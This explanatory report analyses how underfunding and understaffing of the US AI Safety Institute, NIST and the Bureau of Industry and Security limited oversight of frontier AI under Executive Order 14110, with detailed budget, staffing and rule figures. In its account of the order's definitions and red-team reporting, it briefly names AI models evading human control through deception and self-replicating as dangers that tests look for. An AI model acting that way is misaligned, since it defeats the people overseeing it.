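# Underfunding of the US AI Safety Institute and Commerce Department offices as a limit on oversight of frontier AI

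## What did the 2023 executive order ask the Commerce Department to do?

In October 2023 the US government told the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report on their work to the Commerce Department. The offices responsible for collecting those reports and developing the science to interpret them may have had too little money and too few specialists to use them.

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a written presidential directive, on 30 October 2023. The 36-page text, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covers many subjects, including hiring, housing and health care. Two sections concern the Commerce Department's oversight of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. Section 4.1 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards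 agency, to write guidance and help build tests. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs export controls, was responsible for collecting them.

### Guidance and tests

NIST is a non-regulatory agency that develops measurement methods and publishes standards, which companies mostly follow by choice. Section 4.1 of the order gave it more of this work. By 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing, NIST had to produce guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, including companion documents on generative AI for its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software. It also had to launch an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

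The order also required NIST to write procedures for developers to follow in red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm or reveal dangerous abilities, so that they find the flaws before somebody else does. NIST also had to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available.

Neither section mentions an AI safety institute. Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced one within NIST to support the department's new duties and lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The announcement coincided with an international AI safety summit in Britain, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. The department created the US AI Safety Institute (the Institute, from here on) by its own decision, without a law from Congress.

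### Reports

Section 4.2 applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, where the model learns without people labelling the answers, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The model also has at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and works across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs at a high level, or could with easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

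The definition gives examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model that can perform such tasks meets the definition even if its safeguards make it refuse.

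This is awkward to apply before a model is trained, because nobody can tell whether it lowers the barrier to a biological weapon without testing it. A company can estimate in advance how much computing power a training run will use, so the order set numerical thresholds for computing power, which were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others.

| What triggered a report | Threshold in the order |
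|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in total |
| Acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |
| A foreign customer's training run on a US cloud service (proposed rule only) | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster of the size above |

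An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to do the arithmetic for a model at the threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a few weeks is more realistic. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at full speed would pass it in about seventeen minutes.

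Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to set up the reporting requirement. A company above the reporting threshold had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about its current and planned training and about who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the company also had to describe how it protected them and the training process from intruders. It had to report its red-team results and what it had done in response. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

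The red-team reporting in section 4.2 relied on NIST's work under section 4.1. Companies were to report how their models performed in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST had written that guidance, they would report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Two companies could therefore submit results from quite different tests, and anyone comparing the results would have to understand both tests. A staff shortage at NIST would thus have made the reports to BIS harder to interpret, even if BIS had everything it needed.

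Section 4.2 also does not assign anyone to analyse the reports or specify what should happen if one is alarming.

For foreign customers, Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce only to propose regulations. US cloud companies would have to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would include at least that person's identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the US companies the same information and verify their own customers' identities.

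### What the two offices could and could not do

Section 4.2 names only the Secretary of Commerce, but in practice the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested the information from companies. It sent a one-off survey to selected AI companies in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would require regular reports (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*).

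The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law of 1950 that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. According to *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony for Congress's audit agency, these include the power to survey industry for vulnerabilities, which a 2012 order delegated to Commerce. BIS had mostly used these compulsory surveys for one-off studies of defence-related industries, and according to Bullock it had carried out one on artificial intelligence in 1994.

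Using the power for an open-ended reporting system was new, and several prominent Republicans called it unlawful. Bullock disagrees, because the statute is broadly worded and defines national defence to include, for example, protecting critical infrastructure. He adds that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies, and that none of those that commented on the proposed rule objected to mandatory reporting itself. His reading of the statute seems better, though no court settled the question.

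Sections 4.1 and 4.2 compelled companies only to provide information. A company needed no licence to train or release a model, and neither NIST nor BIS could order it to delay, change or withdraw one. A developer that reported a frightening red-team result, along with whatever it had done in response, had met its duty. The Institute's work could gain legal force only through another agency, and the White House's budget request the following spring described its guidance as being for "regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement". More staff would not have changed these limits, which are separate from the question of money. An office can fail to act on a report because it cannot understand it or because it has no power to act, and the two failures look much the same from outside.

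### Why the order came without money

Biden could assign the work, but Congress had to fund it. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", a clause that the Congressional Research Service quotes in *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending*. An appropriation is the money that Congress lets an agency spend in a fiscal year. Officials cannot get around the clause by issuing instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, Supreme Court cases establish that the executive branch may not use its other powers to compel payments from the Treasury, directly or indirectly.

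Under Section 13(b), agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations". This is stock wording that also appears in President Donald Trump's later orders on AI. In practice, though, an agency that gets no new money for a task has to do it with its existing staff and funds, or do less of it.

Fiscal 2025 shows how agencies are supposed to get new money. A US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. During 2023, agencies estimated their needs and argued about them with the White House budget office. In March 2024, the President sent Congress his request. The *Department of Commerce* chapter of the President's 2025 Budget asked for $65 million for the department's AI work, including the Institute, and said this sum "would allow Commerce to successfully implement central components" of the order. It also asked for $223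 million for BIS to spend on export enforcement, identifying technologies to control, and regional expertise. The chapter does not list the AI reports among the purposes of the BIS money. It is only three pages long, so the omission proves little by itself, but it suggests that the reports were a low priority.

The President's budget request does not bind Congress. Appropriations committees in the House and the Senate write their own bills for Commerce and a group of other agencies, and they can raise, cut or ignore the President's figure. The agency has an appropriation once both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it. Congress can also pass an authorisation, a law that creates a programme or sets a spending level for it. An authorisation provides no money, so a programme can be authorised but unfunded for years.

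Congress is supposed to finish its annual spending bills by 1 October but rarely does. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that keeps agencies near the previous year's funding and usually blocks new work. An established office can operate under one, but a new office is much worse off because it had no funding the previous year and depends on what its parent agency can spare.

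Biden signed the order a month into fiscal 2024, before Congress had finished that year's spending bills. Congress could still add money to them, but the first full request that the White House drew up with the order in mind was for fiscal 2025, which began on 1 October 2024. By then, the deadline for the reporting duty had passed eight months earlier, and the deadline for NIST's guidance two months earlier. Even if Congress had granted the full $65 million on time, the money would have arrived after the work was due.

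Budget documents also count staff in two ways, and confusing them gives a wrong idea of an office's size. A position is an approved job, whether or not it is filled. A full-time equivalent is one year of full-time work. If an agency gets twenty new positions and fills ten on 1 October and ten on 1 April, it has twenty positions but fifteen full-time equivalents for that fiscal year. If slow hiring delays all twenty people until 1 July, it has only five full-time equivalents.

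### Revocation

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14110 is the 59th of 78 items on that order's list, and the opening statement of reasons, which is mostly about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, does not mention AI. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which told White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The Institute survived under other names. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, through the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By November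 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI.

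## How much money and how many people did the AI Safety Institute have?

From 2024 to 2026 the Institute had about $10 million a year from Congress and probably fifteen to twenty staff. In at least the first year, the $10 million came out of the budget of NIST's other laboratories. The staff figure is an estimate because NIST's budget tables count everyone at the agency who works on AI and do not list the Institute separately.

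### The first $10 million

Congress passed the fiscal 2024 spending bill in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. It included "up to $10 million" to establish the Institute. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer called the money a down payment and said he had fought for it.

*NIST Budget Update*, by the acting head of NIST's programme office (Szakal, 2024), lists the $10 million as a reprogramming of research money that NIST already had, although that announcement made it look like extra funding. The same bill cut that research money from $890 million to $857 million, so NIST's laboratories lost $33 million and had to find up to $10 million more for a new office.

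*Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, correctly notes that NIST's total budget fell by more than 10 percent that year. But that figure overstates the cut to NIST's own work because it includes earmarks, which Congress passes through NIST to outside projects of its choosing. Without earmarks, Szakal's figures show a fall from about $1,233 million to $1,157 million, or 6 percent. The smaller cut was still awkward because NIST had just received a long list of new duties.

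### Leaking roofs

Building repairs suffered most. Congress cut NIST's own facilities money by about a third, from $130 million to $88 million, when the agency already had a repair backlog of over $1 billion. Szakal's list of planned work includes leaking roofs and façades, underground utilities at the main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and safety projects. Routine annual costs took $54.6 million of the $88 million. At the remaining $33 million or so a year, clearing the backlog would have taken about thirty years, assuming no new repairs were needed.

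Congress already knew this. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a plan to recover from "long-term, inadequate funding of all facility needs" at NIST. Szakal quoted that passage in his request for more money.

It is harder to say how much the buildings affected AI work. Robusto, whose memo links to a March 2024 Washington Post investigation into the decaying laboratories, writes that the budget cut caused "major operational challenges" for NIST's AI efforts. But the memo gives no example of an AI test that a bad building delayed or spoiled, and its purpose was to win NIST more money. Evaluating a language model takes computers, a good network and sometimes a secure room, but not the tightly controlled air and temperature that some of NIST's physical measurements need. A leaking roof therefore probably hurt the Institute less than it did the physicists.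 The network is a more likely problem, because NIST's 2025 facilities request included money to modernise it for future data and computing demands. The backlog also made it harder for NIST's managers to find money for a new office.

Congress later eased the shortage by providing $128 million for repairs in fiscal 2026. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, that was $40 million more than the previous year.

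### The 2025 request

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* lists a base of 28 positions and $35.0 million for the agency's AI budget line. NIST asked for another 44 positions and $47.7 million, which would have brought the line to 72 positions and $82.7 million. These figures are for NIST alone, unlike the department-wide $65 million.

The $47.7 million request covered more than the Institute, although people often quote it as the Institute's alone. NIST said the money would fund the Institute, including its guidelines, benchmarks and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It would also fund general AI research, standards and testing, including help for organisations that wanted to use NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST did not divide the money between these two uses, so the request does not show how much the Institute would have received.

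The 44 jobs were for fourteen computer scientists, twelve IT specialists, ten social scientists, four programme managers and four administrative staff. Salaries ran from $75,251 to $163,796. NIST assumed that filling the posts would take a quarter of the first year, so the 44 positions came to 33 full-time equivalents.

Only $5.7 million of the increase, about 12 percent, was for pay and benefits. Another $14.0 million was for grants and $13.5 million for research contracts, so more than half of the money would have gone to people outside NIST. Most of the rest was for communications and utilities, other services, equipment and supplies. The plan was to build a research programme around a fairly small core staff, and the Institute would have been well short of a large testing staff even if Congress had approved the full increase.

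NIST also had to state what the requested increase would achieve, measured by the number of benchmarks it would evaluate using newly developed AI testbeds. It forecast three in 2025, rising to twelve in 2029, with the increase, and none in any of those years without it. The forecast shows that NIST did not expect to build new testing infrastructure out of its existing budget. However, an agency asking for money has a strong incentive to make the alternative look bleak, and the Institute did test models without the increase.

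The Senate's appropriations committee agreed to fund NIST's request in full, according to Robusto, while the House proposed $83.5 million less. The two chambers never settled the difference. A NIST budget timeline shows that Congress instead passed a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025. This extended the previous year's budget, so NIST's laboratories again received $857.2 million and did not get the additional $47.7 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the Institute received another $10 million.

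### A loan for technology

The Institute's one other source of money was an award it won in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help agencies improve their technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the award as a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute was to use the money to create evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, and develop good practice, in order to "ensure the secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government".

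That purpose is narrower than the Institute's mission, as IFP acknowledges, but the two probably overlapped a lot in practice. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is equally useful to a government department that wants to buy the model and to someone overseeing its developer. However, the money was temporary, which made it a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

IFP adds half of the loan to the 2026 appropriation and gets an operating budget of about $15 million. This may be slightly too high, because NIST's later budget tables show a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for "IT modernization" in 2025, presumably the first instalment, but none in 2026.

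### 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, Congress again gave the office, by then called CAISI, $10 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work, lists this as part of $55 million for AI at NIST. NIST's own figures are slightly higher, at $11 million and $56 million, possibly because of rounding or an adjustment for inflation.

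NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent that year, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but almost all of the increase was earmarks. The March 2026 presentation *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed that the money for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13 million.

The Trump administration then asked for a large increase for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million and 34 positions on top of the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) gives the total as $28 million, but the formal request is the better source. NIST planned to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

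The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million, including cuts of about a third each to quantum science and biotechnology. CAISI was one of the few parts of NIST that the administration wanted to grow.

Congress has not settled the office's funding for this fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the Commerce-Justice-Science bill in a party-line vote on 13 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). In June, Roll Call (2026) reported on a separate bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the office, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In early December 2026, the government was running on a stopgap that keeps funding at existing levels until 11 December. The office therefore began its fourth fiscal year with funding at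 about the same rate as its first. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap to last until February or March.

| Fiscal year | Request | What the Institute received | NIST's laboratories, without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None specific to the Institute | Up to $10M, from existing NIST funds | $857.2M, down from $890.5M |
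| 2025 | $47.7M more for NIST's whole AI line | $10M | $857.2M |
| 2026 | Not separately stated | $10M ($11M in NIST's tables) | $843.9M |
| 2027 | $27M for CAISI | Undecided; stopgap at existing levels | $729.2M requested, $725.4M in the House bill |

The Technology Modernization Fund money comes on top of the amounts for 2025 and 2026.

### What $10 million buys

If the Institute had $10 million to spend in a year, the number of people it could employ would depend on what each person needed besides a salary.

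NIST's 2025 request was $47.7 million for 44 new positions, or about $1.08 million each. At that ratio, $10 million supports nine people, including their equipment and contracts. If the whole $10 million went to staff, at an assumed $300,000 each for pay, benefits and office costs, it would pay for 33 people but leave nothing for the computing they would need to test a large model.

| Basis | Cost per person | People for $10M | What the cost includes |
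|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 request | $1.08M | 9 | Staff, equipment, and large grants and contracts |
| NIST's 2027 request for CAISI | $472,000 | 21 | Staff, equipment and smaller contracts |
| IFP's cost for a specialist | $350,000 | 28 | Staff and their support costs |
| Assumed round figure | $300,000 | 33 | Staff only, with no computing |

Nine people is too low an estimate of the Institute's size, because more than half of the 2025 request would have gone to outside researchers. Pay and benefits make up about 32 percent of the 2027 increase, compared with 12 percent in 2025. The 2027 share is a better guide because NIST drew up that increase for this office alone and had two years of experience by then.

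IFP's method gives nearly the same answer. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200 and an all-in cost of about $350,000 per person, then adds 10 percent for other overheads. To that total it adds 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing. Each person then costs $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18, or about $454,000, so $10 million pays for 22 people.

$10 million pays for about twenty people and a modest amount of computing. Those twenty have to include the director, the administrators and whoever deals with foreign governments and standards bodies, as well as specialists in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and machine learning. That might leave two or three people for each danger listed in the executive order. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything that the Trump administration had assigned to it by 2026. IFP wants a bigger CAISI, but even half its estimate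 would be far more than $10 million.

### Counting the staff

NIST's budget documents give staff figures for its AI line in several years. They seem to show rapid growth.

| Fiscal year | Positions in NIST's AI line | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (base for the 2025 request) | 28 | 28 |
| 2025 (actual) | 81 | 67 |
| 2026 (planned) | 93 | 82 |
| 2027 (requested) | 127 | 111 |

The increase from 28 to 81 probably reflects reclassification rather than hiring. Between the two documents, NIST reorganized its whole budget into new categories, and the AI line in the later one probably includes people whom the earlier one counted elsewhere. Congress had also refused the 44 new positions and kept the laboratories' budget flat, which makes hiring on that scale unlikely. The figures for 2025 onwards are comparable with each other but not with the 2024 figure.

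All of these figures are also too large for the Institute. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) divided its AI work between CAISI, a programme in its Information Technology Laboratory, and a group that helps NIST's own staff use AI. If CAISI's share of the AI line's staff matched its share of the money ($11 million of $56 million), it would have had about sixteen full-time equivalents in 2026. The same calculation for 2025 gives thirteen. These estimates are crude, because the Institute may have spent a larger share of its money on staff than the other groups did. But they are not far from the twenty or so that $10 million would support, and they fit ABC News's description of the office as "tiny".

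The number of people working at the institute may have been higher. NIST's recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, invites experts to join as guest researchers as well as federal employees. In December 2024 NIST had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral fellows, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). A guest researcher may not fill a NIST position, so an office can have more people than its budget tables show.

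NIST's budget tables show that it had an appropriation of $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, or 75 percent. It committed 97 percent of its appropriation for quantum science and 98 percent for biotechnology. NIST planned to catch up on AI in 2026 by committing $70.0 million against an appropriation of $56.0 million. The tables do not show why the money was delayed or whether any of it belonged to the Institute. The year's turmoil over staff is an obvious possible cause. Whatever the cause, at least part of NIST's AI programme had money in 2025 that it could not or did not use, and a larger appropriation alone would not have solved that problem.

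### Recruiting and losing people

The pay NIST can offer is low for this field. The 2027 request includes two posts for senior specialists in cyber offence, one at $143,913 and one at $169,279, the highest salary on the list. IFP assumes $195,200 for a typical specialist in its cost model, and thinks senior researchers would need salaries above the normal federal cap, which NIST could pay under special hiring authorities. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty", which are temporary government jobs. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit AI researchers faster.

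Job security, which might make up for lower pay, looked doubtful from early 2025. That February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. It was targeting workers on probation, typically in their first year, because they are easier to dismiss. Most of the Institute's staff were still on probation because the office was new, and Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the plan might end the Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year.

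The Institute survived, and the AI budget line was due to grow in 2026, but NIST's staff shrank. Full-time equivalents in its main research account fell from 2,490 in fiscal 2023 to 2,218 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 272, or 11 percent. That drop includes resignations, retirements and unfilled posts as well as dismissals, so it is not a count of how many of the planned 500 dismissals took place. It also understates how many people had left by the end of fiscal 2025, because someone who left that spring still counts for the months they worked.

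The office's leadership was unstable again in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the NIST director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, and that Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the office, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent director.

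By then the office was also losing its independence from the White House, and possibly some of its senior people. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both of whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the office. Some observers told ABC News that closeness to the President could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. But the office had about twenty people, and the three officials were a large share of those who knew how to run it.

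## Could the Bureau of Industry and Security have handled the reports?

BIS was roughly thirty times the size of the Institute in 2024, but most of its staff worked on export controls. It met the order's first deadline by surveying AI companies, and later that year it proposed a rule requiring regular reports. It asked Congress to fund three analysts and almost $5 million in outside services to handle the reports, but Congress kept its budget flat.

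### An export-control agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $191 million and 585 positions for fiscal 2024. Its main job is to decide which American goods, software and technology can be exported, and to catch people who export them illegally. *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025*, its request to Congress, puts 247 of the positions in enforcement and 218 in Export Administration, the division that issues licences. The other 120 were in management, which included a programme on the risks of foreign technology in American supply chains.

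Export Administration also surveys industry under the Defense Production Act, so that division was responsible for the reports from AI developers. It already had a heavy workload. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed 38,398 licence applications and about 72,000 requests for exemption from tariffs on steel and aluminium. It also reviewed 385 filings on foreign investments for security risks, and added 465 entries to its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

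Much of this work ran on software nearly twenty years old. Companies applied for licences through a system from 2006, and BIS agents managed their investigations in one from 2008. Licence applications had risen by 157 percent since 2006, from 14,966 to 38,398, and BIS wrote that both systems were "buckling" under the workload, though it wrongly put the increase at over 250 percent. BIS also reported that a typical search for a company of interest and its shipments took 59 hours.

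BIS planned to take AI companies' first notices by email, so the companies would probably not have used either system. The old software is more relevant as a sign that the agency had little capacity for extra work.

The agency also had many empty jobs. In fiscal 2023 it had 585 positions but only 415 full-time equivalents, and management had 120 positions but only 21 full-time equivalents. Part of the gap arose because some positions were new and funded for only part of the year. BIS ended that year with $10.3 million unspent, more than it would soon request for the whole AI order. So in 2023, at least, slow hiring as well as a lack of money held the agency back. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, the unspent balance had fallen to $1.1 million by the end of fiscal 2024.

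### The survey of January 2024

A BIS industry study typically takes two to three years, from the questionnaire to a final report with recommendations. Biden's order gave the agency 90 days to start collecting information from AI developers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

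The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that by September the department had received initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. The responses are not public, and the Defense Production Act forbids BIS to publish them unless the President decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence.

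The rule BIS proposed that September does not include the number of companies that received the survey or any conclusions BIS drew from the answers. But it would let companies that had already submitted complete information report only what had changed since, which suggests that at least some of the answers were usable.

BIS could therefore collect information from the leading developers on time and without a new appropriation. The public record contains almost nothing about whether anyone there could learn much from the answers.

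### The proposed rule

The survey was a one-off, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". To meet that requirement, BIS proposed a rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September 2024 with a month for public comment.

The rule covered any American individual or organisation, including universities and the foreign branches of American companies, and anyone located in the United States. They had to report if they were training a model above the order's main threshold, or obtaining or developing a large cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months. "Training" included later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a model already trained on its main body of data. For clusters, the rule raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, three times the figure in the order, so it would not have covered some clusters that met the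 order's definition. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data, which had a much lower threshold, to a separate survey.

On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed BIS a notice of what it was doing or planning. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, from training plans to red-team results, and anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security. The company would have had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have had seven days, though it could have asked for more time.

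A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could fall silent.

These deadlines applied only to companies, and the rule set none for BIS to send its questions or finish reading the replies. If a company had filed its notice on 15 April and BIS had sent its questions the same day, the answers would have arrived by 15 May, leaving two months before the next notice was due. Any delay at BIS would have shortened that period, and even two months was very short for a team used to studies lasting two or three years.

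BIS expected few respondents. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology companies, and expected the number to grow. The range is strangely wide, since BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague to protect the companies' answers, or it may not have known the exact number.

The rule estimated the total burden on companies at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. The rule does not estimate how much time BIS's own staff would need.

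The rule rests on the Defense Production Act, which is about industry's ability to supply national defence, so BIS gave defence reasons for wanting the reports. It wrote that they would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models and whether military suppliers could rely on them. BIS also expected them to show whether the models were secure against cyberattacks, and whether the country needed to prepare for an enemy or a terrorist group using similar models.

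Only part of this concerns the danger a frontier model poses to the public. An analyst could assess well whether military suppliers had access to the best models without judging whether one of those models could help somebody make a pathogen. But when it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put safety first, calling the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

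### Three analysts

BIS drew up its budget request six months before it proposed the rule. The President's budget chapter omitted the AI reports, but the agency's own request covered them. BIS asked for $8.892 million and ten positions to carry out the order, about 4 percent of its total request of $223.4 million.

It split the sum between two teams. Export Administration would get $5.605 million and three positions for the reports from AI developers and owners of computing clusters. The supply-chain programme would get $3.287 million and seven positions for the reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

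So BIS wanted more than twice as many people to watch foreign customers as to follow the companies building frontier models. This is natural for an export-control agency, whose staff mainly look for foreign buyers who are hiding something. The seven would have been a policy writer, four investigators and compliance specialists, and two intelligence researchers.

The three people for the developer reports were all trade and industry analysts. One was a senior analyst at GS-14, near the top of the 15-grade federal pay scale, with a salary of $157,982. The other two were at GS-12, with salaries of $112,425 each. All three salaries were well below the $195,200 that IFP assumed for a typical AI specialist.

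Of the $5.605 million, $4.806 million, or 86 percent, was for services from outside the government. Pay and benefits for the three analysts came to $387,000, or 7 percent, partly because BIS assumed the jobs would be vacant for a quarter of the first year.

BIS said it had to "obtain the necessary technical expertise" through data and analysis tools, a team to assess compliance with the survey, and a secure way to collect companies' confidential data regularly. This list doesn't clearly include machine-learning researchers, although the contracts could have paid for some. Contracting for expertise was probably quicker than hiring staff, since contractors can pay more than the government does. But three BIS employees, none of them hired as an AI specialist, would then have had to judge the quality of the contractors' work.

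The order doesn't say who should analyze the reports, but BIS told Congress that once it had the data, the Secretary of Commerce would have to "regularly assess the capabilities" of companies developing these models. BIS evidently expected to do at least some of this assessment itself.

Like NIST, BIS had to state what would happen without the money. For the developer and cluster reports, it wrote that it would be "unable to implement requirements under Section 4.2" of the order, and it gave the same answer for every year from 2025 to 2029. It wrote that it would be unable to implement the cloud reports "without a decrease to other mission requirements".

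The longer sentence means that BIS could process the cloud reports if it took people off other work, while the shorter one rules that out. The shorter version is a strong claim for an agency that had already surveyed the developers without the money, although a single survey is much less work than quarterly reports on the same subjects.

### What BIS offered to cut

The same request proposed cuts to work that the AI reports would depend on. Congress had limited spending in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, and BIS expected the cost of its existing work to rise by $18.2 million, so it proposed savings of the same amount. Half of the increase, $9.1 million, came from higher payments to a fund run by the department's central management.

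One cut was $3.944 million from contracts for Defense Production Act surveys. BIS was using the same kind of survey, run by the same division, to collect the AI reports. BIS said it would switch to smaller, cheaper studies that relied on its existing staff, and acknowledged that it would have fewer specialised contractors to move to additional studies.

Export Administration would therefore have gained $4.806 million for outside services on AI and lost $3.944 million for outside services on surveys, a net gain of $862,000. A survey of AI developers might have benefited, since the new money was for that purpose, but most of that money would have come from cuts to surveys of other industries.

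BIS proposed a larger cut, of $9.031 million, to the supply-chain programme, which was to handle the cloud reports. It would give up some contract support and a planned secure facility where staff could work with classified intelligence. BIS had wanted the facility for reviews of foreign technology, not for AI, but the same staff would have needed somewhere to compare cloud companies' reports with intelligence on foreign hackers. BIS said the programme's core work would not suffer, but it also forecast that reviews would take longer because staff would have to share classified space with others.

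| Item in the 2025 request | Money | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers and cluster owners | +$5.605M | +3 |
| Reports on cloud companies' foreign customers | +$3.287M | +7 |
| Contracts for Defense Production Act surveys | −$3.944M | 0 |
| Secure facility and contract support for the supply-chain programme | −$9.031M | 0 |
| Total | −$4.083M | +10 |

The total is only a rough guide, because both cuts also affected work unrelated to AI. It does show that the two teams would have ended up with more staff and less money overall, even if Congress had granted everything BIS wanted.

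BIS also asked for $3.5 million to begin replacing its old licensing and investigation software, and offered to cut $5.25 million from its IT and telecommunications contracts.

### What Congress provided

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025, the same as in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure follows from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*, which describes the $235 million for fiscal 2026 as an increase of $44 million.

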